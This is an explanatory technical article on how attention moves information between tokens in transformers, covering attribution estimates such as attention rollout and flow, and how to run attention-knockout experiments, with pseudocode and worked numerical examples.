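# How attention carries information between groups of tokens, and how blocking it tests whether context matters

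## How attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that represents text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Most of the computation changes each vector separately. Only attention moves information from one token's vector to another's, so anything a document in the prompt contributes to the answer has to pass through attention.

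Researchers can test whether a context matters with a technique called attention knockout. They choose a source group of tokens, such as a retrieved document, and a receiver group, such as the question or the position where the answer begins. They then block attention between the two groups while the model runs and check whether the output changes. Blocking the attention is easier than knowing what information has been cut off, because information can also reach the receiver through tokens in between.

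### Tokens, hidden states and the residual stream

A model first looks up a learned vector, the embedding, for each token. It then sends the whole row of vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP. The vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update for token i at layer ℓ as

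x_i^ℓ = x_i^(ℓ−1) + a_i^ℓ + m_i^ℓ

where a is the output of the attention part and m the output of the MLP. The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales each vector and mixes nothing across positions. In most models the MLP works on the vector that attention has just updated. In GPT-J, one of the two models that Geva and colleagues studied, the two parts run side by side on the same input.

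The plus sign in the formula means that a layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. The running sum at one position, starting from the embedding, is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that one layer writes to and any later layer can read. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer actively removes it, and the paper reports hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, while a single attention head often works with 64 or 128, so a hidden state can hold information about several other tokens as well as its own.

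After the last layer, the model turns a hidden state into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax converts these scores into probabilities. The model predicts the next token using only the final hidden state at the last position. Any information it uses from the prompt must therefore be in that vector, so blocking tests often use the last position as the receiver.

### The attention formula

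At every position, attention multiplies the hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys settle which positions read which, and values hold what the reader receives. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer. With the mask written out as a term of its own, as in Chedid's *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), it reads

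Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M)V

The rows of the matrices Q, K and V are the query, key and value vectors, one per token, and d is the length of a query or key. The score for position i attending to position j is the dot product of query i and key j, divided by √d. This division keeps the scale of the scores steady as d changes. If the components are independent with mean zero and variance one, the dot product has variance d, and dividing by √d brings the variance back to one. The model then adds the mask entry M_ij to the score. The softmax exponentiates the masked scores in row i and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives nonnegative weights that sum to one. The output at position i is the average of the value vectors under those weights.

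In a language model that predicts the next token, M is the causal mask. Its entries are zero where j is at or before i, which leaves those scores unchanged. They are minus infinity where j comes after i, which makes those attention weights zero because the exponential of minus infinity is zero.

Suppose the third token in a row of four has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the first three positions and 3 for the fourth. With no mask, the weights would be 24, 9, 3 and 64 percent, so the third token would read mostly from the token after it. The mask sets the last weight to exactly zero, and the other three rise to 67, 24 and 9 percent because the row still has to sum to one. The same renormalisation happens when a researcher puts extra minus infinities into M to block a link that the causal mask leaves open.

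Each position contributes its value vector, scaled by its attention weight. Chedid notes that shifting an amount δ of weight from source 2 to source 1 changes the output by δ(v₁ − v₂), which is zero if the two value vectors are equal. A large weight is therefore poor evidence of a large effect on the output.

Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. GPT-3, Chedid's example, has 96 heads per layer. Each head uses 128-dimensional queries, keys and values, while the residual stream has 12,288 dimensions. Vaswani and colleagues put the head outputs side by side and multiply the result by one output matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding each result to the stream, so it makes sense to study or block heads separately. They also show that a head's work has two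 separable parts. The attention weights determine which tokens information moves from and to, and the value and output matrices determine what the head reads from the source token's stream and how it writes this into the destination token's stream.

Geva and colleagues treat each entry in the matrix of attention weights as a link between two hidden states, which is the most useful view for planning a test. This link, called an attention edge, carries information from one position to another within a layer, in a single head or in all of them.

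### Why nothing else crosses positions

Vaswani and colleagues apply the feed-forward network (MLP) to each position "separately and identically", so changing the vector that enters the MLP at position 5 does not change its output at position 6. The MLP's Jacobian is therefore block-diagonal, which is how Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, justifies leaving MLPs out of a theory of how influence spreads across a prompt. Normalisation, the residual addition and the last step to logits also act on each position separately. Attention is the only remaining operation, so Geva and colleagues conclude that any critical information that moves between positions must move through attention, and they base their method on this conclusion.

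As an extreme case, Elhage and colleagues describe a zero-layer transformer, which has only an embedding and an output step. It cannot move information from other tokens, so the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow the present one, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Adding MLPs without attention would make the model more flexible, but its prediction would still depend only on one token and its position.

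The argument applies to standard transformer layers. Some newer models also include recurrent layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones without attention. In those models, information can still reach later tokens when attention is blocked.

Attention moves the information stored at a position rather than the word itself, and the MLPs there may have changed that information a good deal before a later head reads it. Geva and colleagues studied prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the model should continue with "Apple", a word that doesn't appear in the prompt. They found that early MLPs added related attributes to the vector at the last token of the subject, and that attention heads in upper layers then extracted the right attribute and moved it to the last position. They observed this kind of extraction in about 70 percent of predictions.

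### Decoders, encoders and two meanings of "cross-attention"

The causal mask blocks a token's attention only to the tokens that come after it. Models that generate text need this mask because they are trained to predict every next token in a passage at once, and without it they could copy the answers from the input. Models built this way are called decoders, and most current language models are decoder-only.

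In a decoder, the order of the prompt determines which direction information can move between two groups of tokens. If a document comes before a question, the question tokens can attend to the document, but the document's hidden states are the same whatever question follows. A test that blocks attention with the question as the source and the document as the receiver would therefore find no effect, because the causal mask already blocks that direction.

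An encoder has no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other. This suits models that process a finished text, such as BERT. The document and the question can affect each other's representations from the first layer on, and information can pass from the question to the document and back. Separating two groups of tokens in an encoder therefore means blocking attention in both directions.

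Vaswani and colleagues built the original transformer for translation, with an encoder to read the source sentence and a decoder to write the target sentence. Each decoder layer had a second attention step in which the queries came from the decoder and the keys and values came from the encoder's output. They called this encoder-decoder attention, but it is now usually called cross-attention. It has its own matrices and its own softmax, so switching it off leaves the mechanism for attention among the decoder's own tokens unchanged.

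Some writers also use "cross-attention" for attention from the question to the document inside one decoder-only model. "Between-group attention" is the better name, since such a model has no separate cross-attention step. The document and the question form one sequence of tokens and share one softmax, and the boundary between them is only a choice of which positions to group together. This matters in practice because blocking edges inside a shared softmax raises the remaining weights in the same row, as in the example with four tokens.

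### Direct reads, relays and the induction head

Within a single layer, a token can receive only information that other positions held when the layer began. With more layers, information can also travel indirectly. An intermediate token attends to the source in one layer, and the receiving token attends to the intermediate token in a later one. Lee and Clark (2026), in *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling*, distinguish the direct connection between two tokens, which takes one attention edge, from the indirect paths through the tokens between them, which they collectively call the runway.

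The receiver has much less control over information that arrives through relays. Its own query and the source's key determine how strongly it reads the source directly. When it reads a relay, however, it gets a vector that already mixes information from many tokens, and Lee and Clark note that it cannot isolate the part that came from the source. Some of the source always reaches the relay, because softmax gives a weight above zero to every position the mask leaves open, so each token takes in a little of every earlier one. A blocking test that cuts all the edges from receiver to source therefore still leaves the relays in place.

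The best-understood relay is the induction head, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models with two attention layers and no MLPs. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) write its rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that if B followed A earlier in the text and A appears again, the head predicts B. In their example, the head predicts "sat" after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat".

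This takes two heads. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "sat" reads the token before it and writes into the stream at "sat" that the preceding token was "cat". In the second layer, the query at the final "cat" matches the key at "sat", which now carries this information, so the second head reads from "sat". The value it reads identifies the word "sat", and the head raises the logit for that word.

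A one-layer model cannot check how a word was used the last time it appeared, because first-layer keys come from the embeddings, and the embedding of "sat" contains no information about the words before it. Elhage and colleagues show that a one-layer model without MLPs amounts to a table of word pairs plus patterns of the form "A … B C", in which an earlier A changes how likely C is to follow B. Such a model can still copy a word to a place where that word often fits.

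The mechanism in the example needs the first "cat", but the final "cat" never has to read it, so the mechanism would still work if a researcher blocked the edge from the final "cat" to the first one in every layer. Blocking the edge from "sat" to the first "cat" in the first layer would break it, although the model makes its prediction at neither of those tokens. The information that "sat" receives from "cat" ends up in a key, where it determines where the later head reads. The content that this head moves to the final "cat" is "sat" itself.

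Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head shapes the keys of another. In Q-composition, it shapes the queries instead. In V-composition, the second head passes on information that the first head moved, so the two act as one "virtual" head. For example, two previous-token heads in a row would move information from two tokens back. V-composition contributed little in their two-layer model, but they thought it might matter more in larger models, since the number of possible pairs of heads grows with the square of the number of layers.

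The evidence for the mechanism is strong in small models. Elhage and colleagues gave their model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, so that knowledge of language could not help, and the induction heads still attended to the right places. They later found a bug in their code and corrected one diagram. The corrected diagram still showed the main link to the previous-token head, but it also showed that two of the induction heads draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The two-head account is therefore a minimal version of the mechanism.

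Olsson and colleagues then followed 34 transformers through training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, each removing a single head. Induction heads formed early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the same period in which the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They describe their evidence that these heads account for most of this ability as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but only correlational for large models. Large models do contain induction heads, usually several, and the later study *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?* examines why there is more than one.

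### Counting the routes

It is possible to say exactly how many ways information has of getting from one token to another in a decoder. Picture a grid with positions along one side and layers along the other. A route starts at the source's embedding and ends at the receiver's final hidden state. In each layer it either stays at its position or jumps to a later one, and the mask rules out going back. If the receiver is d positions after the source, the route has to divide d steps among L layers, and the number of ways to do so is

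C(d + L − 1, d)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. For a distance of 10 and a model with 32 layers this gives 1,121,099,408 routes.

Only 32 of these routes are direct reads, one for each layer in which the jump could happen. With one relay, there are 9 possible relay tokens and 496 ways to pick the two layers, which gives 4,464 routes. In general, C(L, k) × C(d − 1, k − 1) routes make k jumps. The largest group in this example, nearly 379 million routes, goes through seven relays. All the heads in a layer count as one edge here. If each head were counted separately, with 32 heads per layer, there would be 1,024 direct reads instead of 32.

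The number of routes grows quickly with the distance between tokens. *RIFT* (Jin, Dong and Li, 2026) uses an equivalent formula for a 28-layer model and finds 28 routes to the answer position from the token just before it, and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. An encoder has even more routes because they can also go from later tokens to earlier ones. With 11 tokens and 32 layers, there are 11³¹ routes, or about 2 × 10³².

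There are far fewer edges than routes. For an input of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (2026) counts 5,022,103 edges between 6,302 nodes, and all but about 9,300 of the edges are attention edges. There are too many routes to test one at a time, but blocking a single edge closes a huge number of them at once, and a researcher can block any set of edges in one run of the model.

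A route between two tokens may exist but carry no information. If the attention weights stay fixed, the strength of a route depends on the product of the weights along it, so two jumps of weight 0.01 leave a factor of 0.0001. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024), Barbero and colleagues bound the influence of an input token on the last hidden state by a sum of such products over all routes. The last token has only one route, which stays in its own column. The earlier a token is, the more routes it has, and many weak routes can add up.

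In an untrained model, attention is close to uniform, with position i giving a weight of about 1/i to each token it can read. Chowdhury worked out that, combined with residual connections, this gives strong influence to the start of the prompt and the very last token, and little to the middle. Measurements on an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model with 2,048 tokens matched the predicted profile with a rank correlation of 0.99. After training, the broad shape remained but had sharp spikes, some of them at the boundaries between documents.

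Training seems to concentrate the flow of information into fewer routes. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) start from the view that any one prediction probably depends on only a small part of the model's full computation graph. Jin and colleagues used 576 prompts and four models to look for the strongest single route from the token that held the answer to the position that had to produce it. In 94 to 100 percent of cases, that route was one direct jump. They judged strength by attention weights and did not confirm the routes by blocking them. Their prompts were also short (307 tokens at most), and their models were small.

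Even if the finding is correct, it concerns only the token that holds the answer. One task lists records such as "river: M" and asks for the letter that belongs to "river". Attention may well carry "M" directly to the final position. But to pick "M" over the other letters, the model must have already linked it to "river". If it does this the way an induction head does, attention carried information from "river" to the position of "M" some layers earlier.

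## Estimating the flow from attention weights before intervening

Even a short prompt can have millions of attention edges, so a researcher needs some idea of where to block before starting. Several methods give a rough idea by estimating how much each token contributes to a later token, using attention weights or other numbers from a single forward pass (one ordinary run of the model on the prompt). These methods take little compute because they don't change the model's computation, but for the same reason they cannot establish that the output would change if the context were cut off.

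### Raw weights

The simplest estimate is the attention mass, which is the sum of the weights that the receiver group puts on the source group, usually averaged over heads. If the answer position puts weights of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 on the three tokens of a document, the document's mass in that layer is 0.2. A long document gets more mass than a short one just by having more tokens, so the number means little without a comparison.

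The computation is trivial, but storing the weights may take a lot of memory. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 weight matrices, each with a million entries for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Some fast implementations, such as FlashAttention, never store the full matrices. The relevant weights can then be recomputed from the hidden states, as *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) does.

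Raw attention weights leave out the value vectors, the MLPs and everything that happened in other layers. The last omission gets worse with depth, because each hidden state mixes in more of the other tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured the effect in a six-layer encoder they had trained to predict whether a missing verb was singular or plural. They replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then computed the rank correlation between these changes and the attention weights, which is 1 if the two orderings agree and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.69 for the first layer, but −0.11 for the third and 0.29 for the sixth.

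### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input tokens. Attention rollout treats each weight as the share of a vector that comes from another position. It averages the heads in each layer, then averages the resulting matrix W with the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual stream:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Multiplying the matrices A of all the layers gives each position's estimated share from each input token.

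Take a decoder with two layers and three tokens: a context C, a relay R and a question Q. In both layers, the weights in the order C, R, Q are [1, 0, 0] for C, [0.5, 0.5, 0] for R and [0.2, 0.3, 0.5] for Q. Averaging with the identity leaves C's row as it was, and gives [0.25, 0.75, 0] for R and [0.1, 0.15, 0.75] for Q. After two layers, Q's share from C is

0.1 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.2125

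Each term is one route from C to Q. Q can read C in the second layer (0.1), read R in the second layer after R has read C in the first (0.0375), or read C in the first layer and keep that information through the second (0.075). The same calculation gives Q a share of 0.225 from R and 0.5625 from itself.

The relay carries only about 18 percent of the share from C, so based on rollout, the direct edges would be the first to block. Rollout can also be used to estimate roughly how much of the share would remain. Blocking Q's edge to C in both layers raises Q's weight on R from 0.3 to 0.375, because the remaining weights are renormalised. If the other scores stayed the same, Q's share from C would fall to 0.047, slightly more than the relay carried before.

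The forecast depends on strong assumptions. Like raw weights, rollout ignores value vectors and MLPs, and it also sets the residual stream's share at one half in every layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) calls this equal split unjustified. Abnar and Zuidema point out that rollout also favours early tokens in a decoder, because more positions can read them. If the example had 32 layers with the same weights, Q's share from C would be 99.9 percent, because C can read only itself and every other token takes in a little more of C at each layer. Abnar and Zuidema worked with encoders and recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can read before using either method on a decoder.

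Attention flow uses the same matrices A but treats their entries as capacities. It computes the largest total flow that the network allows between a hidden state and an input token. Each route can carry only as much as the edge with the smallest capacity allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the route. In the example, the three routes from C to Q can carry 0.1, 0.15 and 0.1, for a maximum flow of 0.35, compared with 0.3 from R. Attention flow therefore ranks C above R, which reverses rollout's ranking. The relay's share of the flow from C is also higher, at 43 percent compared with 18 percent under rollout.

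In the six-layer encoder, both methods matched the placeholder test much better than raw weights did. By the last layer, the rank correlation with that test was 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for attention flow. The advantage nearly disappeared in DistilBERT, a small pretrained encoder that Abnar and Zuidema tested on sentiment classification. The correlation with gradient scores, another estimate of importance, was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for attention flow.

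Abnar and Zuidema give the computation required as proportional to d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for attention flow, where d is the model's depth and n is the number of input tokens. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, these expressions come to 32 million and about 10¹⁵, so attention flow is practical only for short inputs. *Generalized Attention Flow* (2025) also computes a maximum flow, but takes the capacities from a separate "information tensor" instead of using raw attention weights.

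Even a good estimate of the flow may not explain an error. Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, used raw attention weights and attention flow to study why translation models sometimes drop a "not". They did not find a lack of flow from the negation word to the decoder that could explain the omissions.

### Adding the size of the value vectors

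Since a weight only scales the value vector, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measure the length of the whole contribution,

‖α f(x)‖

where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the source's hidden state after the head's value and output matrices. The length equals α times ‖f(x)‖, so the extra work is one vector length per token and head.

Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. But Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia sequences through the model and found that the vectors sent from these tokens were generally small. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.06 for ordinary words. A head seems to attend to the separator when it has no information to collect. Such a token is called an attention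 sink, and in decoders it is often the first token.

Norm-weighted attention still describes only one step. It ignores the direction of the vectors, so two large contributions that cancel each other both count as large. It also leaves out what the MLPs and later layers do with the result. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* tested several scores on sentences where one cue word determines the grammar of a masked word. For example, "pictures" requires "do" rather than "does". BERT chose correctly in 96 percent of cases, so it must have used the cue. Raw weights identified the cue less well than random scores. Norm-weighting did much better than raw weights, but when the calculation also included the residual connection and normalisation, the scores made it look as if BERT could not use the cue at all. Value zeroing, the paper's own method, which removes a token's value vector and measures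 the change, did identify the cue.

### Gradient saliency

A backward pass computes gradients, which measure how quickly the output would change if the embedding of each input token changed slightly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the log-probability of the answer as the output and score each source by summing the absolute values of the derivatives over its tokens. Because the derivatives run through every layer, the score includes relays and MLPs as well as direct reads.

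However, a derivative describes a very small change, and removing a document is a large one. If the model already gives its answer a probability near 1, changing the document slightly may have no effect, even though removing it would change the answer. The score also doesn't identify the layer or route involved. One can take the derivative at each layer's hidden states instead of at the embeddings, but *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* found gradient methods unsuitable for comparing layers. The method also needs at least one backward pass, which takes more time and memory than a forward pass.

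### Information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* maps the edges behind one prediction. It starts from the final hidden state at the last position and works down through the layers. At each step, it keeps the edges whose importance exceeds a chosen threshold, then repeats from the positions those edges lead to.

The hidden state y at each step is a sum of vectors: the residual stream plus what each token sent through each head, or the residual stream plus the MLP output. The importance of a vector z depends on how close it is to the sum:

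proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

Here, a vector's length is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Dividing each proximity by the total gives importances that add up to one. If y = (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), the proximities are 3 and 1, and the importances are 0.75 and 0.25. A vector that points against the sum gets zero, so the map can miss an edge that removes information.

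The method takes the attention weights as given and does not account for how the queries and keys produced them. This is a serious gap for mechanisms like induction heads, where the relay's information matters because it changes a key. The method also counts an edge as important if it makes up much of the hidden state it feeds, whether or not that part affects the answer.

The method's main advantage is speed. It took 5 seconds on a batch of 50 examples, while ACDC, an automated search that swaps activations between runs and tests the effect, took 8 minutes. For the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the routes in GPT-2 Small contained mostly the attention heads that earlier intervention studies had found. They also contained heads that were active on almost every prompt, but these disappeared when the researchers subtracted the results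 for prompts with three different names.

*The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used information flow routes alongside path patching, which replaces the signal along a chosen path. According to the paper, information flow routes do not require carefully matched pairs of prompts, but they tend to give larger circuits with more generic parts. When planning a blocking test, listing too many parts is probably less harmful than listing too few.

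### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019 researchers disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of their experiments used text classifiers much simpler than a transformer. In these classifiers, a recurrent network computes a hidden state for each word, and one attention layer averages these states for the classifier.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give a different prediction. Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the weights had a rank correlation of 0.37 with gradient scores and about 0.30 with the effect of deleting each word. Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the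 prediction by no more than 0.01. They found such weights for many texts. In one negative review, most of the attention was on "waste", but moving it to "was" barely changed the prediction.

One exception was a classifier that detected diabetes in hospital records. A few specific words strongly indicated the diagnosis, and changing the weights did change the prediction. The correlations were also much higher, 0.65 for the film reviews, when a simple layer that processed each word separately replaced the recurrent network. A recurrent network spreads information from each word over its neighbours, so the weight on one hidden state no longer corresponds to one word.

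Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. This is close to an attention knockout in a model with a single attention layer. Removing the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one, but in 84 to 90 percent of cases neither changed the decision. They also removed weights one after another until the decision changed. In every model with an encoder, ordering the weights by gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as ordering them by size did. In models without an encoder to mix information between words, ordering by size worked about as well as ordering by gradient, or better.

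Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to the search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, with no model that would produce them. An average review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights give nearly the same output. Finding another explanation also does not make the first one false.

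They backed this up with experiments. Forcing uniform weights on the classifier for one news dataset lowered its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention was hardly needed there and the dataset could not settle the question. They also trained complete models to make the same predictions with different, "adversarial" attention weights. They succeeded, though the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave the weights to a simple classifier that processed each word without its neighbours. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones, so the original weights contained information about which words mattered. On one medical dataset, though, the adversarial weights did just as well as the originals.

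*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried and failed to train such alternative models for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention may be harder to replace in tasks where the model has to find something specific in the text.

Much of the dispute was about what "explanation" means. Wiegreffe and Pinter separate a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output. They defend attention mainly as a plausible explanation, and say that their results should worry anyone who wants "one true, faithful interpretation". A test of whether context matters needs a faithful explanation. Transformers make this harder because they mix information between tokens in every layer.

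### Recent tests against interventions

*Progressive Cramming* (2026) provides the clearest recent comparison. It optimised a single vector until a frozen model could reproduce a whole passage from it. Placing this vector before the original text lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, from about 62 to 41 percent. The vector also drew 20 to 60 percent of the attention in some layers, so those layers seemed the most likely cause of the drop.

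The layers with the most attention on the vector were late ones, but blocking any one of them made almost no difference. When the researchers blocked layers cumulatively from the first one upwards, accuracy returned to normal after only a few layers. When they started from the last layer and worked down, accuracy stayed low until they reached the early layers. Two smaller models behaved the same way. Testing only the layers with the most attention would therefore have missed the cause. The vector is artificial and sits in the first position, where attention sinks are common, so the mismatch between attention weights and the effects of blocking may be smaller for ordinary text.

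In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased attention instead of reducing it. They added a bonus to the attention scores of punctuation marks and words such as "of" and "the", which raised the attention on them by 16 to 24 percent. Predictions did not improve in GPT-2 or a small Llama model, and the effects in two other models were mixed or slightly harmful. This evidence is weaker because the Llama results rest on two random seeds each, and because they confirmed the rise in attention only over a distance of five tokens, while the predictions that failed to improve were tested at distances of 40 to 90 tokens.

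Attention weights can also be nearly the same when behaviour differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases where an instruction forbade a word that the model was otherwise likely to use. The forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it avoided it.

The best case for using the weights comes from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who stopped treating all heads alike. Their method, AT2, gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a source s as

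score(s) = Σ θ_ℓh · Attn_ℓh(s)

where Attn is the attention that head h in layer ℓ pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and the sum runs over all heads and layers. To learn the coefficients, they masked random halves of the sources in every layer and head and measured how the probability of the answer changed. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 such masks each, or about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new answer took less than half the time of one forward pass.

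AT2 predicted the effect of masking about as well as methods that run many new masks for every example, and consistently better than gradients or a plain average of the weights. The plain average did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions also worked well on specific tasks. So attention weights carry information about influence, but learning which heads' weights predict it took thousands of interventions on the same model. The score estimates the effect of hiding a source from the whole model, and does not show which layers or relays the information passed through.

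### Choosing what to block

These estimates are best used to choose candidates for a blocking test. Raw or norm-weighted attention can suggest heads and layers, and rollout or information flow routes can suggest relay tokens. For example, *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) calls the heads from its initial search "correlational candidates" and then blocks their edges to see whether they matter. The candidates should also include some layers and tokens with little attention, because selecting only by high attention would have missed the early layers in *Progressive Cramming*.

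A report should use the effect of blocking as its measure of influence, and should not present attention weights or attention entropy (how widely a position spreads its attention) as influence. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) points out that entropy does not identify which part of a prompt supports an answer, whereas blocking tests a specified part, though the result still depends on the prompt and the layers chosen.

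## Blocking attention between two groups of tokens

In an attention knockout, as Geva and colleagues named it, the model runs twice on the same prompt, once normally and once with extra minus infinities in the mask M. Deleting the document from the prompt would be a less precise test, because it hides the document from every token and moves all later tokens to new positions.

### The steps

The first step is to give every position in the prompt exactly one group label. This includes the tokens of the chat template and the token that many tokenisers add at the start, which shifts every later position by one. Some tokens straddle a boundary, for example when a tokeniser merges a full stop with the line break after it. If any part of such a token belongs to the document, putting the token in the source group is safer. Printing each token next to its label catches most mistakes.

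The experimenter then chooses the receiver, the source, the layers and the heads. To test whether the answer position gets information directly from a document in layers 10 to 19, the experimenter sets the last position as the receiver and every position in the document as the source, and blocks attention between them in all heads of those ten layers. For a 200-token document and a model with 32 heads per layer, this blocks 64,000 attention edges.

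The rest is adding the minus infinities, running the model and comparing the outputs:

```
receivers = [i for i in positions if group[i] == "answer"]
sources   = [j for j in positions if group[j] == "context"]

# one matrix per layer and head; row i reads column j
block = zeros(n_layers, n_heads, n, n)
for layer in chosen_layers:
    for head in chosen_heads[layer]:
        for i in receivers:
            for j in sources:
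                block[layer, head, i, j] = -inf

# inside every attention layer of the model:
#   scores  = Q @ K.T / sqrt(d) + causal_mask + block[layer]
#   weights = softmax(scores)     # over the columns of each row
#   output  = weights @ V

normal  = run(model, prompt, block=zeros_like(block))
blocked = run(model, prompt, block=block)
effect  = logprob(normal, answer) - logprob(blocked, answer)
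```

A full array like this wastes memory. For 32 layers of 32 heads and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it has about a billion entries, or 2 gigabytes at two bytes each. If the block covers all heads, a single matrix of a million entries is enough, and the code can reuse it in every chosen layer.

Every receiver row must keep at least one open entry. If all the scores in a row are minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero and fills the row with invalid numbers, which then spread through the model. Some code avoids this by using a very large negative number instead of minus infinity. A fully blocked row then gets equal weights on all positions, including future ones, and no error appears. Letting each token attend to itself prevents both problems.

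### Which position is the reader

In the pseudocode, the row is the reader and the column is what it reads, so setting M_ij to minus infinity stops position i from reading position j. Information moves from j to i, but attention "points" from i to j, and papers draw the arrow both ways. Names also vary between papers. Geva and colleagues call the reader the source position and the position it reads the target, which is the opposite of naming the groups by where the information comes from. The wording "position i reads position j" avoids this ambiguity.

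The indices in published formulas need the same care. Geva and colleagues use the row r for the reader and the column c for the position it reads, but require r ≤ c. Their causal mask already blocks every entry with c > r, so the condition should be c ≤ r. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning*, write M_ab = −∞ to stop a position b from reading an earlier position a. If rows are readers, this entry instead controls whether a reads b, which the causal mask already blocks.

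These are probably notation mistakes rather than errors in the experiments. But someone who implemented the second formula as written would block nothing, see no change in the output, and might conclude that the source did not matter.

Layer numbers can also be off by one, because Geva and colleagues number the hidden states and most software counts layers from zero. In their numbering, blocking attention to the states after layer ℓ means changing the mask in layer ℓ + 1.

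### What happens to the remaining weights

Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026), in *WISH*, derive the exact effect of a block on one row of attention weights. Before the block, the weight on position k is

A_k = exp(s_k) / Z

where s_k is the score and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all open positions. Blocking a set R turns exp(s_j) into zero for every j in R. Each of these terms was equal to A_j·Z, so the new sum is Z(1 − Σ_{j∈R} A_j). The other exponentials have not changed, and each remaining weight becomes

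A_k / (1 − Σ_{j∈R} A_j)

If an attention row has weights [0.2, 0.3, 0.5], blocking the first entry divides the others by 0.8, which gives [0, 0.375, 0.625]. The blocked source token's 0.2 is shared between the other two tokens in proportion to their old weights. The other weights would rise by only about 2 percent if the blocked weight were 0.02, but would become ten times as large if it were 0.9.

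The formula applies to each head separately and is exact only in the first blocked layer. In later layers, the receiver's hidden state is different, which changes its queries and therefore the scores.

Masking thus removes the source's value vector from the receiver's output and increases the weights on the other tokens. *SpargeAttention2* (2026), a paper on speeding up attention by skipping some of the tokens, splits the resulting error into a dropped part and a renormalisation part. Suppose the three tokens have values of 4, 1 and 0, using single numbers in place of vectors. The normal output is 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.1, and the masked output is 0.375. Dropping the source lowers the output by 0.8, and the larger weight on the second token raises it by 0.075, for a net change of −0.725.

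In general, the change is

a(v̄_rest − v̄_R)

where a is the total weight on the blocked tokens, and v̄_R and v̄_rest are the weighted average values of the blocked and the remaining tokens. Masking therefore has no immediate effect if the two averages are equal. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) compares deleting tokens with and without renormalisation and comes to a similar conclusion: rescaling can shrink the disturbance when the averages are close, but it can also enlarge it.

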